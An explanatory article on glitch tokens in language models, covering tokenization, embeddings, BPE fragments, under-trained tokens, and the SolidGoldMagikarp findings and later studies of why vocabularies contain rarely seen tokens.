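# Glitch tokens and near-identical token representations in language models

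## What are tokens, and what is a glitch token?

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single bytes, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The model then looks up a learned row of numbers, a vector, for each token and does all its further computation from these vectors rather than directly from letters or words.

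A *glitch token* is a vocabulary entry that reliably makes a model misread, replace or fail to repeat the text it stands for. In the best-known case, reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space, as "distribute". Recent models have glitch tokens too. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that describes an icon library when the prompt contains "fort awesome", but a fort-building game when it contains "fortawesome", which is a single glitch token.

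### From text to a next token

In *Understanding GPT tokenizers*, Willison (2023) ran the sentence "The dog eats the apples" through the tokenizer of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and got five numbers: 464 for "The", 3290 for " dog", 25365 for " eats", 262 for " the" and 22514 for " apples".

Tokens include the spaces before words, so "The" and " the" have different numbers, 464 and 262, and the model has to learn that they are the same word. The Spanish version of the sentence takes eight tokens because GPT-2's vocabulary contains few whole Spanish words, and the Japanese character 片 takes two, neither of which is a character by itself. Whether a glitch token appears can also depend on a space. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a post that traces odd GPT-2 tokens to their origins, gives the example of "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", the way Reddit writes a username. The tokenizer splits it into "u",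 "/", "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp", without using the glitch token " SolidGoldMagikarp", which starts with a space.

The model then looks up each token in a table. GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows, one for each token in its vocabulary, and each row holds 768 numbers in the smallest version of the model. A token's row is its *input embedding*. The rows start out random, and training adjusts them.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier positions to each vector, and a small neural network transforms the result. The token " the" always starts as the same row of the table, but a few layers later its vector in this sentence can also contain information about a dog and about eating.

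Suppose the model has read "The dog eats the" and has to supply the fifth token. It takes the final vector at the last position and compares it with a second set of learned vectors, the *output embeddings*, one for each token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up. The result is the token's *logit*, its raw score. If *h* is the final vector and *E*ᵢ the output embedding of token *i*, then

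logitᵢ = *h* · *E*ᵢ

Here is the calculation with vectors of two numbers instead of 768, made up for illustration, and a final vector *h* = (2, 1).

| Candidate | Output embedding | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| " apples" | (4, 3) | 2×4 + 1×3 = 11 | 73% |
| " bones" | (3, 4) | 2×3 + 1×4 = 10 | 27% |
| " of" | (−1, 2) | 2×(−1) + 1×2 = 0 | under 0.01% |

To get the probabilities, the model raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum over all candidates. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. *Greedy decoding* always picks the token with the highest logit, here " apples". Random sampling would pick " bones" about one time in four. Tang and colleagues use greedy decoding when they test for glitch tokens, so that the same prompt to the same model gives the same answer.

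Some models use the same matrix for input and output, which is called *tied embeddings*. In the toy case, " apples" would then enter the model as (4, 3) and also be scored against (4, 3). *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists GPT-2 as tied and GPT-J, a later model with the same tokenizer, as untied. The difference matters for glitch tokens because training can change a token's two vectors in quite different ways in an untied model.

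### Length, direction and centre

Three measurements come up constantly in work on these vectors, and the toy vectors are enough to show all of them.

The *norm* of a vector is its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. " apples" at (4, 3) has norm √(16 + 9) = 5, " bones" also has norm 5, and " of" has norm √5, about 2.2.

*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their norms, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite). For " apples" and " bones" it is 24/25 = 0.96; for " apples" and " of" it is about 0.18. Land and Bartolo use cosine distance, which is 1 minus this value. Cosine similarity ignores length, so (4, 3) and (8, 6) have a cosine similarity of 1 although the second vector is twice as long.

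The *centroid* is the average of all the embeddings, which in this example is (2, 3). Rumbelow and Watkins compare it to the centre of mass of the cloud of tokens. It is easy to confuse with the origin, the point where every number is zero. A vector with a norm near zero lies near the origin, which is about 3.6 units from the centroid here. A token exactly at the centroid would therefore have a norm of about 3.6, larger than the norm of " of".

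### How a vocabulary gets its entries

Most current tokenizers build their vocabularies by *byte-pair encoding* (BPE). BPE starts from single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

In an invented example, the sample contains "quiz" five times, "quit" three times and "quay" once, and merges cannot cross spaces. The starting vocabulary is the seven letters q, u, i, z, t, a and y.

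| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | The three words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q + u | 9 | qu | qu·i·z, qu·i·t, qu·a·y |
| 2 | qu + i | 8 | qui | qui·z, qui·t, qu·a·y |
| 3 | qui + z | 5 | quiz | quiz, qui·t, qu·a·y |
| 4 | qui + t | 3 | quit | quiz, quit, qu·a·y |

Each row is a merge rule. The tokenizer splits new text into letters and applies the rules in the order it learned them, so the same text always gives the same tokens.

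The token "qui" appeared eight times in the sample after the second merge but not at all after the fourth, because longer tokens had absorbed every occurrence. It is still in the vocabulary, since standard BPE never deletes an entry and the rules for "quiz" and "quit" build on "qui". A model trained on these nine words would never look up the row for "qui". But a user could still produce the token by typing "quip", which would be split into "qui" and "p" if the vocabulary also held the letter "p".

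Tokens like this are called *intermediate fragments*. *BPE Gets Picky* (2024) uses the older name, "junk" tokens, and gives the example "entucky"; *LiteToken* (2026) calls them intermediate merge residues. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitrome", left over from " TheNitromeFan", and that of Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, contains "rastructure". When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rule behind "rastructure", the tokenizer could no longer assemble "Infrastructure" as usual and needed three tokens for it. The model then began to fail on the word, which it had handled before.

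*A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports 13 occurrences of the GPT-2 fragment " practition" in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, compared with 9,942 of " practitioner" and 14,646 of " practitioners". Most of the 13 came from misspellings, words broken by line breaks, or the odd verb "practitioning". One came from "practitionerr", which the tokenizer splits into " practition" and "err".

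### Under-trained, unreachable and glitch

These three terms describe different properties, and a token can have any one of them without the others.

A token is *under-trained* if it appeared rarely in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo call a token *untrained* only when there is clear evidence that it never appeared. A token can be under-trained in one model but not in another with the same vocabulary, because the two can be trained on different text.

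Whether a token is *unreachable* depends only on the tokenizer, so anyone can check it without running the model. Land and Bartolo turn a token's number back into text, tokenize that text, and see whether the same number comes out. In the toy vocabulary, "qui" passes. If someone had added "uiz" by hand without a merge rule, the text "uiz" would come back as "u", "i", "z", and no typed text would ever produce the added entry. Real unreachable tokens mostly arise in a similar way, from configuration errors or from conflicts between learned tokens and manually added ones.

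Whether a token is a *glitch* depends on the model and the test, because the term describes behaviour. Land and Bartolo look for tokens that a model gives less than a 1% probability even when the prompt all but forces it to repeat them, while Tang and colleagues count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 share a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, but on those three tasks the smaller model fails on 22,026 of them and the larger on 15,878, so the vocabulary alone doesn't determine which tokens are glitches. Glitches also vary in severity. Rumbelow and Watkins found that ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" but could easily be made to produce "bsite" in other ways, and they classed such tokens as "merely confused".

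A token can be unreachable without being under-trained. The vocabulary of the open model OLMo v1.7 has over 200 unreachable tokens made of spaces and line breaks, but according to Land and Bartolo, many of them occur in the training data, partly because of an incompatible change in the tokenizer software. Cohere's model Command R has more than 1,400 emoji tokens that are both unreachable and untrained. These should do little harm in ordinary use, because the tokenizer encodes the emoji a user types as other tokens.

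There is less evidence about under-trained tokens that do not glitch. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports that " practition", which occurs 13 times, misbehaved in GPT-2, while " volunte", which occurs 34 times compared with 20,037 for " volunteer", did not. This suggests that a few dozen occurrences can be enough to keep a token from glitching, but one person prompting one small model about a handful of tokens does not establish a threshold.

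The reverse case, a token that fails a test despite plenty of training, is clearer. Jamba, a model by AI21, has a special token that marks the start of a text. Its embeddings show that it was present in training. Yet when Land and Bartolo prompted the model to produce the token, the highest probability they recorded was about one in a hundred million. They attribute such failures to the fact that a start marker appears in inputs but the model never has to predict it. The three-task test can also flag well-trained tokens, since a common word counts as a glitch even if the model's only error is miscounting its letters.

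### One text in many token sequences, many tokens in one place

Two many-to-one relations run through the literature on tokens, and they point in opposite directions.

In one of them, several token sequences, called *equivalent tokenizations*, decode to the same text. The one the tokenizer produces is the *canonical* tokenization, and the others are non-canonical. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, write 𝒯(*x*) for the set of all token sequences that spell out a string *x*. The toy vocabulary allows four sequences for "quiz": the whole word, "qui" and "z", "qu" and two single letters, or four single letters. Repeating "quiz" ten times allows 4¹⁰ sequences, more than a million. A non-canonical tokenization gives the model different vectors from the canonical one, and more of them.

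Instruction-tuned models keep most of their performance when a prompt is split into tokens in an unusual way. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on 20 benchmarks with randomly re-split prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. Splitting the prompts into single characters lowered these figures to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Versions of such models without instruction tuning did far worse. They answered in garbled spelling, as if continuing a text full of typing errors.

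In the other relation, two tokens stand for different text but have nearly identical vectors. This can happen because the tokens have almost the same meaning and use, like "now" with and without a leading space, or because the model has learned almost nothing about either of them.

One pair of rows in the input table can be closer together than another pair and still have a lower cosine similarity. In a model whose ordinary rows have a norm of about 5, two rows at (0.01, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.01) would be only 0.014 apart, whereas " apples" and " bones" are 1.4 apart. But the cosine similarity of the two small rows would be 0.8, lower than the 0.96 of " apples" and " bones".

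If two tokens had identical rows in the input embedding table, swapping one for the other would not change any later step of the calculation, so no layer could recover which one the user had typed. If two tokens have identical output embeddings, they get the same logit whatever the final vector is, so greedy decoding has no basis for choosing between them. When the rows are only nearly equal, a layer can amplify the small difference or lose it, and the embedding table alone is not enough to predict which.

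## What did the SolidGoldMagikarp researchers find?

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found the tokens by accident in January 2023, while they were at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They were searching for inputs that make a language model produce a chosen output, and they noticed the strange tokens when they looked more closely at the embeddings this search depends on.

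### Searching for an input

Rumbelow and Watkins took their method from work on image classifiers. To see what a classifier has learned about goldfish, a researcher can start from a random image and keep adjusting its pixels to raise the "goldfish" score. The final image shows whether the classifier responds to the fish, with its fins and scales, or only to the water where goldfish usually appear.

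A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token can't become slightly more like another token. Its embedding can, so the search works on embeddings:

1. Choose a target, such as " girl", and some starting tokens, and look up the embeddings of the starting tokens.
2. Run the model on these vectors and read off the probability of the target as the next token.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives the direction of change that would raise this probability fastest, and move the vectors a small step that way.
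4. Pull the vectors back towards the embeddings of real tokens. Most points in the space belong to no token, and nobody could type a prompt made of such points.
5. Repeat until a sequence of real tokens makes the target likely.

Rumbelow and Watkins also scaled the embeddings to a common norm during the search, which improved the results.

The prompts this method produces are rarely natural text. One reader of the post built a version that can change only a few tokens in a given paragraph. In a paragraph about COVID-19, with "Majesty" and "74" added to otherwise ordinary sentences, the model gave " 74" a probability of over 99.5% as the next token. The same reader could make GPT-2 output " SolidGoldMagikarp", but only with prompts that already contained it. With a penalty on such repetition, the search failed to do so in about an hour.

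### The same tokens in every cluster

The search works only if tokens with related meanings have nearby embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins had used *k-means clustering* to show that they do. This procedure places *k* centres at random, assigns each token to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Many of the resulting clusters made sense, and they reappeared when the procedure started from different random centres.

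To see what a cluster was about, the two researchers looked up the token closest to its centre. They expected a typical member but kept getting the same handful of tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These tokens rarely belonged to the cluster whose centre they were closest to.

A token can be the closest one to the centre of a cluster it doesn't belong to, as a made-up example with five tokens shows. Cluster A consists of (4, 6) and (4, −6), so its centre is (4, 0). Cluster B consists of (−3, 6), (−3, −6) and (0, 0), so its centre is (−2, 0). The token at (0, 0) belongs to B, whose centre is 2 away, but it is also the closest token to A's centre. It is 4 away from that centre, while A's own two tokens are each 6 away. A token near the middle of the whole set can be the closest one to many centres at once.

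Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed, wrongly, that the tokens lay near the origin. They then guessed that many of them lay near the centroid of the whole vocabulary, which was true for GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2 but not for the largest GPT-2. Web searches for the strings found almost nothing, so they asked ChatGPT about them. Its answers were so odd that they began to test the tokens systematically.

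### Testing the whole vocabulary

Rumbelow and Watkins ran most of the tests on davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, because ChatGPT changed from day to day and users could not control its settings. They wrote twelve variants of the request "Please can you repeat back the string '…' to me?", with small differences in wording and quotation marks.

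The quotation marks matter in this test because they affect how the string is tokenized. A discussion of the follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), gives the example "rawdownload". Directly after a quotation mark, this string becomes the single glitch token 30905. After a space, it becomes " raw" and "download", which ChatGPT repeated without trouble. Someone who ran the test without quotation marks could easily miss the glitch.

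To find more such tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins put all 50,257 vocabulary entries into requests of this kind. They used pattern matching to remove the tokens that davinci-instruct-beta repeated correctly, ignoring differences in capitalization and punctuation, which left a few thousand. They then asked ChatGPT to repeat these in lists of 50, which left 374 that it also failed to repeat. Because they removed a token if either model repeated it correctly, 374 is not the total number of failures for either model.

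They sorted the 374 into 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones. The second group contains many word endings. For example, ChatGPT repeated "ignty" as "sovereignty" and "ysics" as "physics". The researchers later called such tokens "headless" and added "ertain", "acebook" and "ortunately" as examples. These wrong answers contain the string ChatGPT was asked to repeat, so the model evidently identified the token correctly. "ignty" probably appeared many times in the training data, but almost always after the first part of "sovereignty" and hardly ever after a quotation mark. The answer "distribute", by contrast, has no visible connection to " SolidGoldMagikarp".

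The groups overlap. Both published lists include " Leilan" and "aterasu", and the list of weird tokens also includes the word fragment " practition". Rumbelow and Watkins offered that list as a starting point rather than a definitive count, and it later grew from 133 to 141 entries.

GPT-2 and GPT-J were not trained to follow instructions, so they may fail to repeat a string on request for reasons unrelated to the token. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore used a different test for these models. They gave each model three examples, "Turntable", " expectation" and "215", each followed by an arrow and the same string again, and then a fourth string to copy. They tested 85 glitch tokens and, for comparison, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

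| Model | Glitch tokens repeated | English words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-J copied every nonsense string but only a fifth of the glitch tokens, so its failures weren't caused by the text looking strange. The tokenizer presumably split the nonsense strings into short pieces that were common in GPT-J's training data, whereas each glitch token was a single unfamiliar vector. GPT-J is much larger than GPT2-xl but did far worse, so size doesn't explain the differences between the models.

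### What the models answered

ChatGPT most often wrote an opening quotation mark and stopped. For a few tokens it confidently gave a different string, writing "182" for " TheNitromeFan", "reception" for " guiActiveUn" and "Followers" for " Smartstocks".

The answers from davinci-instruct-beta were much more varied. Many were evasive, such as "I can't hear you" or "You are not authorized to access this information." The table shows some other answers.

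| Token in the request | Answer | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| " DevOnline" | "dog" | another word |
| " largeDownload" | "Blurp", "Blurf" | invented words |
| "EStreamFrame" | "SpaceEngineers" | another glitch token |
| "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." | insult |
| "MpServer" | "We are not amused." | joke |
| "SpaceEngineers" | "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D" | spelling of something else |
| "oreAndOnline" | "It's pronounced 'noun'" | pronunciation |

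GPT-2 and GPT-J mostly gave blander evasions and long apologies. Occasionally, GPT2-xl repeated grand proclamations such as "I am the one who is the most powerful in the world".

Such answers may reflect the prompt rather than a hidden personality. One reader gave text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model, a list of glitch tokens, described it as a coded language, and asked for a sentence in which its inventor describes itself. The model replied with a speech by "a powerful being". The reader then sent the same request without any tokens and got a sentence about "a sentient being" striving to fulfil its purpose, so the request alone was enough to produce the theme. This control doesn't cover the insults, which came in response to plain requests to repeat a string. But those requests still put the model in the middle of a conversation with one turn missing, and a rude reply is one plausible way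 to continue such a text.

ChatGPT stopped doing most of this in mid-February 2023. Rumbelow and Watkins added a note to their post on 14 February saying that OpenAI appeared to have patched it, but that the instruction-trained GPT-3 models still behaved as strangely as before. At least one of the tokens also caused errors in GPT-4. In Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, the model reads that string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". These errors are milder than the "distribute" one because most of them keep some of the letters.

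### Different answers to the same request

Rumbelow and Watkins ran their GPT-3 tests at temperature 0, where the model picks the most likely next token instead of sampling at random (greedy decoding). Even so, the same prompt often got different answers when it contained a glitch token. For " guiActiveUn", davinci-instruct-beta answered "You are not a robot." about as often as "You are a banana." Prompts with "StreamerBot" sometimes got an insult and sometimes an evasion.

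They guessed that rounding errors decide between candidates with almost equal logits. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Hardware that runs many additions in parallel may not always use the same order. This makes no difference when one candidate leads by a whole point, but it can change which token is chosen when two logits differ only in their last few digits. The model continues from the token it has just chosen, so the rest of the answer can then differ too.

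This explanation requires the top candidates to be nearly tied, and glitch tokens do not always produce near-ties. *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* (2023) gives the probabilities that several OpenAI models assigned to the token following " SolidGoldMagikarp". In text-davinci-002, one candidate had 99.99%, a lead that rounding could hardly overturn. In davinci-instruct-beta, the token the post describes as strongly favoured had only about 23%, so another token could have been close behind. Nobody in these early posts compared the top two logits in a case where the answer changed, which would have tested the explanation directly.

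The instability also limits what the published examples can show. Rumbelow and Watkins rarely repeated a prompt more than 15 times, so they will have missed rarer answers. Changing the quotation marks in a prompt from single to double often produced a completely different reply.

### Several tokens, one answer

If a model reads one token as another word, it may also read several different tokens as the same word. The best early evidence is the string " newcom". Rumbelow and Watkins tested 133 glitch tokens with the twelve requests and collected many thousands of answers from davinci-instruct-beta. They estimated that about 15% of the answers contained " newcom". When asked for " TheNitrome", the model replied, "You can't repeat back the string ' newcom'." Three other strings also came up repeatedly, but much less often.

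| String in the answer | Glitch tokens that led to it |
|---|---|
| " newcom" | " TheNitrome", "GoldMagikarp", " guiActiveUn" and others |
| "slaught" | "GoldMagikarp", " Skydragon", "SpaceEngineers" |
| "senal" | "oreAndOnline", "GoldMagikarp", " externalToEVA" |
| " volunte" | "Downloadha" |

Several glitch tokens did produce the same answer, but these shared answers look like pieces of "newcomer", "slaughter", "arsenal" and "volunteer" rather than ordinary words, and " volunte" is itself a rare fragment. The models could easily repeat " newcom" when asked, and GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no preference for it. Rumbelow and Watkins wondered whether such tokens have a privileged position among GPT-3's embeddings, but they could not check because OpenAI had not released them.

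"GoldMagikarp" appears in three of the table's rows, and in another answer the model replaced it with "SpaceEngineers". The output depended on the wording of the request, so davinci-instruct-beta doesn't always replace a given glitch token with the same string. It comes closer to doing so for a few tokens. For example, it answered "Deity" to all twelve requests to repeat " Dragonbound".

Asking for one glitch token could also produce another. A request for "龍喚士", a Japanese term from a mobile game, could produce " Dragonbound", which the model replaced with "Deity" when asked for it directly. The model may be able to output the " Dragonbound" token given the right input, or it may have spelled the same string with several ordinary tokens. The posts record only the text of the answers, which would look the same in both cases.

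ChatGPT's substitutions were more stable. When Rumbelow and Watkins first found them, they stayed the same over many attempts. Two weeks later, however, the substitute for " Smartstocks" had changed from "Followers" to "406", and after that the token only made ChatGPT stall. In the known examples, each token also had a different substitute, but the stalling may hide a many-to-one case. A commenter on the second post suggested that ChatGPT was producing the special end-of-text token. If so, it was replacing most of the glitch tokens with the same token, which users couldn't see. Fell, who later searched ChatGPT for more such tokens, observed that its responses seemed to partly reflect the spelling or meaning of some, while its interpretations of others changed every time.

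Different models substitute different words for a glitch token, but related models make similar substitutions. According to *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, text-davinci-003 almost always began its substitute for " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "dist", as in "distribute", and text-davinci-002 with "dis", as in "disperse". OpenAI had built both from the same base model, code-davinci-002, which gave each beginning a probability of about 32%. The older base model davinci gave each less than 0.04%. Later training seems to have made each model favor one of two readings that the base model already had, which is why such substitutions can help identify the base model.

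A model that repeats a token wrongly might still read it correctly and fail only when it has to write it. To separate these two problems, a reader ran a small experiment that asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with each glitch token, a task in which the model never has to produce the token itself. For " SolidGoldMagikarp" the list began "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate, Divide, Spread", as if the token were a word meaning something like "distribute". For " gmaxwell", the username of a Bitcoin developer, the list correctly began "Cryptocurrency, Blockchain, Bitcoin", which shows that a model can fail to repeat a token and still have learned what it refers to.

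### The first explanations

Rumbelow and Watkins proposed that the tokenizer and the models had learned from different text. Many of the strings look like Reddit usernames or text from game logs and the internal systems of online shops. If OpenAI used such pages to build the vocabulary but left them out of the more carefully chosen training text, the model would have a token for " SolidGoldMagikarp" but almost no examples of its use. They called this a partial explanation. It explains why the model fails on the token, but not why it answers "distribute" in particular.

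In the second post, the researchers added that the embeddings of these tokens might have stayed close to their random starting values. *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* builds on this by suggesting that some of them happen to lie near the embedding of a real word. That could explain why models replace these tokens with unrelated words, and why models with a common base give similar answers. It fits " gmaxwell" less well. The model listed correct associations for that token, which suggests it had learned something about the token from text, so the embedding had probably moved away from its starting value.

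Another suggestion was that the models treat a glitch token as a blank, but ChatGPT did not do so in the cases tested in *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), the two researchers' third post. When people asked it for a poem about " Mechdragon", it wrote about "I" or about AI in general, as if the subject were missing. But when the researchers sent requests that really did leave the subject blank, ChatGPT asked what they meant or wrote laboured verse about emptiness.

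Rumbelow and Watkins had no good argument for why the tokens should gather near the centroid, and one commenter objected that the clustering was a peculiarity of GPT-2 that should not carry over to GPT-3. The objection is hard to dismiss, because they observed the clustering in GPT-2 and GPT-J, while the most striking answers came from GPT-3 and ChatGPT. They did not have the embeddings or training data for GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so they could not check whether their explanation held for those models.

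## Why do vocabularies contain tokens the model has hardly seen?

Developers build a tokenizer before they train the model, usually from a smaller body of text, and then keep its vocabulary. A string that was frequent enough in that text to become a token may hardly appear in the model's training data. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that this had happened to " SolidGoldMagikarp", but they had no access to GPT-3's training data. Open models allow a better test because several share a vocabulary but were trained on different text.

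### One vocabulary, different training text

Land and Bartolo counted under-trained tokens in two such groups of models. In each model, they tested the 2% of tokens whose embeddings looked least trained, and confirmed a token as under-trained if the model almost never repeated it when prompted to.

| Vocabulary | Model | Parameters | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 0.4 billion | 49 of 999 |
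| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 6 billion | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia | 6.7 billion | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | 7 billion | 178 of 993 |

OpenAI made one vocabulary for GPT-2, and the developers of Phi-2 and GPT-J reused it for models trained on other text. Another vocabulary comes from the Pile, a large public text collection on which GPT-NeoX and Pythia also trained. OLMo's developers reused that vocabulary with different training data. In both groups, the models with a reused vocabulary have more confirmed tokens than the others. For example, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

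The models also differ in more than their training text. GPT-2 has tied embeddings and the other two models with its vocabulary do not, so Land and Bartolo had to use different measures to choose which tokens to test. The models also differ in size, and counts can vary a lot with size even within one family. Google's Gemma has 3,161 confirmed tokens in its 2-billion-parameter version and 800 in its 7-billion-parameter version, a factor of about four, which is as large as the gap between GPT-J and GPT-2 Medium. But size alone does not explain the pattern, because the larger Gemma has fewer such tokens, while the larger models in the GPT-2 group have more.

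Pythia and OLMo offer the cleanest comparison. They have the same vocabulary, nearly the same size and untied embeddings, but Pythia has 14 confirmed tokens and OLMo has 178. They are also known to differ in *weight decay*, a training rule that shrinks a model's weights slightly at every step. In Pythia it shrinks only the embeddings of tokens that appear in that step, while in OLMo v1.7 it shrinks all embeddings, including those of tokens that never appear. This difference could account for part of the gap. Land and Bartolo think it may affect how badly rare tokens behave, but they know of no systematic comparison in recent models.

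A vocabulary can contain tokens that never occur in the model's training text, even when both are built from the same collection. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that 50,063 of the 50,277 entries in the GPT-NeoX vocabulary occur in Pythia's training text of about 300 billion tokens. The other 214 never occur, although Land and Bartolo confirmed only 14 tokens for Pythia. The two figures are compatible because Land and Bartolo excluded about 700 entries that their prompts could not test, such as unreachable tokens and incomplete characters, and these probably include many of the 214.

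Some of the highest counts come from models whose developers extended an existing large vocabulary. StableLM 2, which uses a lightly modified version of GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, has 138 confirmed tokens out of 1,997 tested. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which adds 28,000 tokens to the same base, has 556 out of 2,540. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, which adds about 50,000, has 2,450 out of 2,966. Since over 80% of the tokens tested in Qwen1.5 were confirmed, there are probably more among those Land and Bartolo did not test.

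### Leftovers from merging

The tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed in both GPT-NeoX and Pythia include "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", which look like pieces of "AFFIRMED", "taxpayer" and "affidavit". These are intermediate fragments, which can appear even when the tokenizer's training text closely matches the model's, because BPE keeps every token it creates on the way to a longer one.

BPE numbers tokens in the order it creates them, so the numbers show how a fragment fell out of use. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " TheNitrome" (42089) and " TheNitromeFan" (42090) are consecutive tokens, presumably because the shorter string hardly ever appeared without "Fan". By contrast, " practition" (17629) was a frequent token for thousands of merges before " practitioners" (24068) and " practitioner" (32110) replaced it in almost all of its occurrences.

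*LiteToken* estimates how common such fragments are. It divides the number of times a token appears by itself in the finished tokenization by its total number of appearances, including those inside longer tokens. For example, a string that occurs 1,000 times, 980 of them inside longer tokens, has a ratio of 20/1,000, or 2%. A low ratio isn't enough to identify a fragment, because the prefix "re" also occurs mostly inside longer tokens. The method therefore also requires the token's neighbours to be predictable on at least one side. This is true of " includ", which is nearly always followed by one of a few endings, but not of "re", which can precede almost anything.

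On a large collection of English web text, this method classed 4.1% of the English part of BLOOM's vocabulary as fragments, 5.1% of Qwen's, 8.0% of GPT-4o's and 10.4% of Gemma 3's. The cut-offs differ between types of tokenizer, so these figures do not reliably rank the vocabularies. They are also not counts of glitch tokens, because many fragments get some training from misspellings and unusual punctuation. Fragments occur in other languages too. For example, Qwen's vocabulary contains "莫名其", the first three characters of a four-character Chinese idiom, which are not used without the fourth.

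### One source can be enough

BPE counts how often a pair of units occurs, but not in how many documents, so a string can enter the vocabulary just by being repeated often enough in a single file. Land and Bartolo found examples in StarCoder2, an open model for computer code, whose developers published the text they used to build its tokenizer. Several long tokens that begin with "Loremipumdolorsitamet" came from one document that demonstrates how long a Java variable name can be. The token "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for a group of Swiss German dialects, came from one file of solutions to a word game.

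Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, point out that the Java token contains a typo, "ipum" for "ipsum". Other programmers using the same filler text would therefore not produce the token. The vocabulary also contains the pieces BPE built the token from, and many of those are under-trained too.

This cause matters more in some vocabularies than in others. Chizhov and co-authors categorized the 2% of tokens that looked least trained in three code models. In StarCoder2, which has a vocabulary of 49,000 tokens, 44% of this group were all or part of a variable or function name. In Qwen2.5-Coder, whose vocabulary is three times as large, 93% were words or characters in non-Latin scripts.

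A mismatch can also arise when the two bodies of text come from the same source, if the vocabulary is built from a small sample. The same researchers collected about 14 million code files, built a BPE vocabulary from a random 0.25% of them (36,052 files), and trained a small model on text from the whole collection. Of the 646 tokens they tested, 640 were under-trained. Text from a project called FHIR had added "FHI", "FHIR" and "PHPFHIR" to the vocabulary within the first 5,000 merges. In a sample this small, a single repetitive project can outweigh strings that are common across the whole collection.

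### Bytes, added tokens and clean-up

Some vocabulary entries could not have appeared in the training text. Many tokenizers have a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, so that they can represent any character. But 13 of these bytes never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard way to store text as bytes. Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral also have byte tokens for ordinary characters that already have their own tokens, so their tokenizers never produce many of these byte tokens. StarCoder2's vocabulary instead lacks a token for one byte that UTF-8 does use, and when that byte appears in a text, the tokenizer inserts the end-of-document marker.

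Developers also add tokens by hand, often as spare entries for later use. Land and Bartolo found 1,542 untrained special tokens in Jamba. Changing a tokenizer can also accidentally leave ordinary tokens unused. StableLM 2 inherited tokens for multi-digit numbers from GPT-4's vocabulary, but its developers then split all numbers into single digits, so those tokens were no longer used. However, tokens that should be untrained, such as a marker for a hidden word, sometimes show signs of training, probably because programming guides mention them in ordinary text.

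Finally, developers may clean the tokenizer's training text differently from the model's. GPT-2's embeddings look untrained for the tab and for the carriage return, a character Windows uses at the end of lines. The main source of under-trained tokens in Mistral's vocabulary is its many tokens that combine punctuation with a carriage return. Yi, a model trained mainly on English and Chinese, has the tokens "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Programmers write a line break as a backslash followed by "n", so a faulty clean-up step may have removed the backslash and left the letter.

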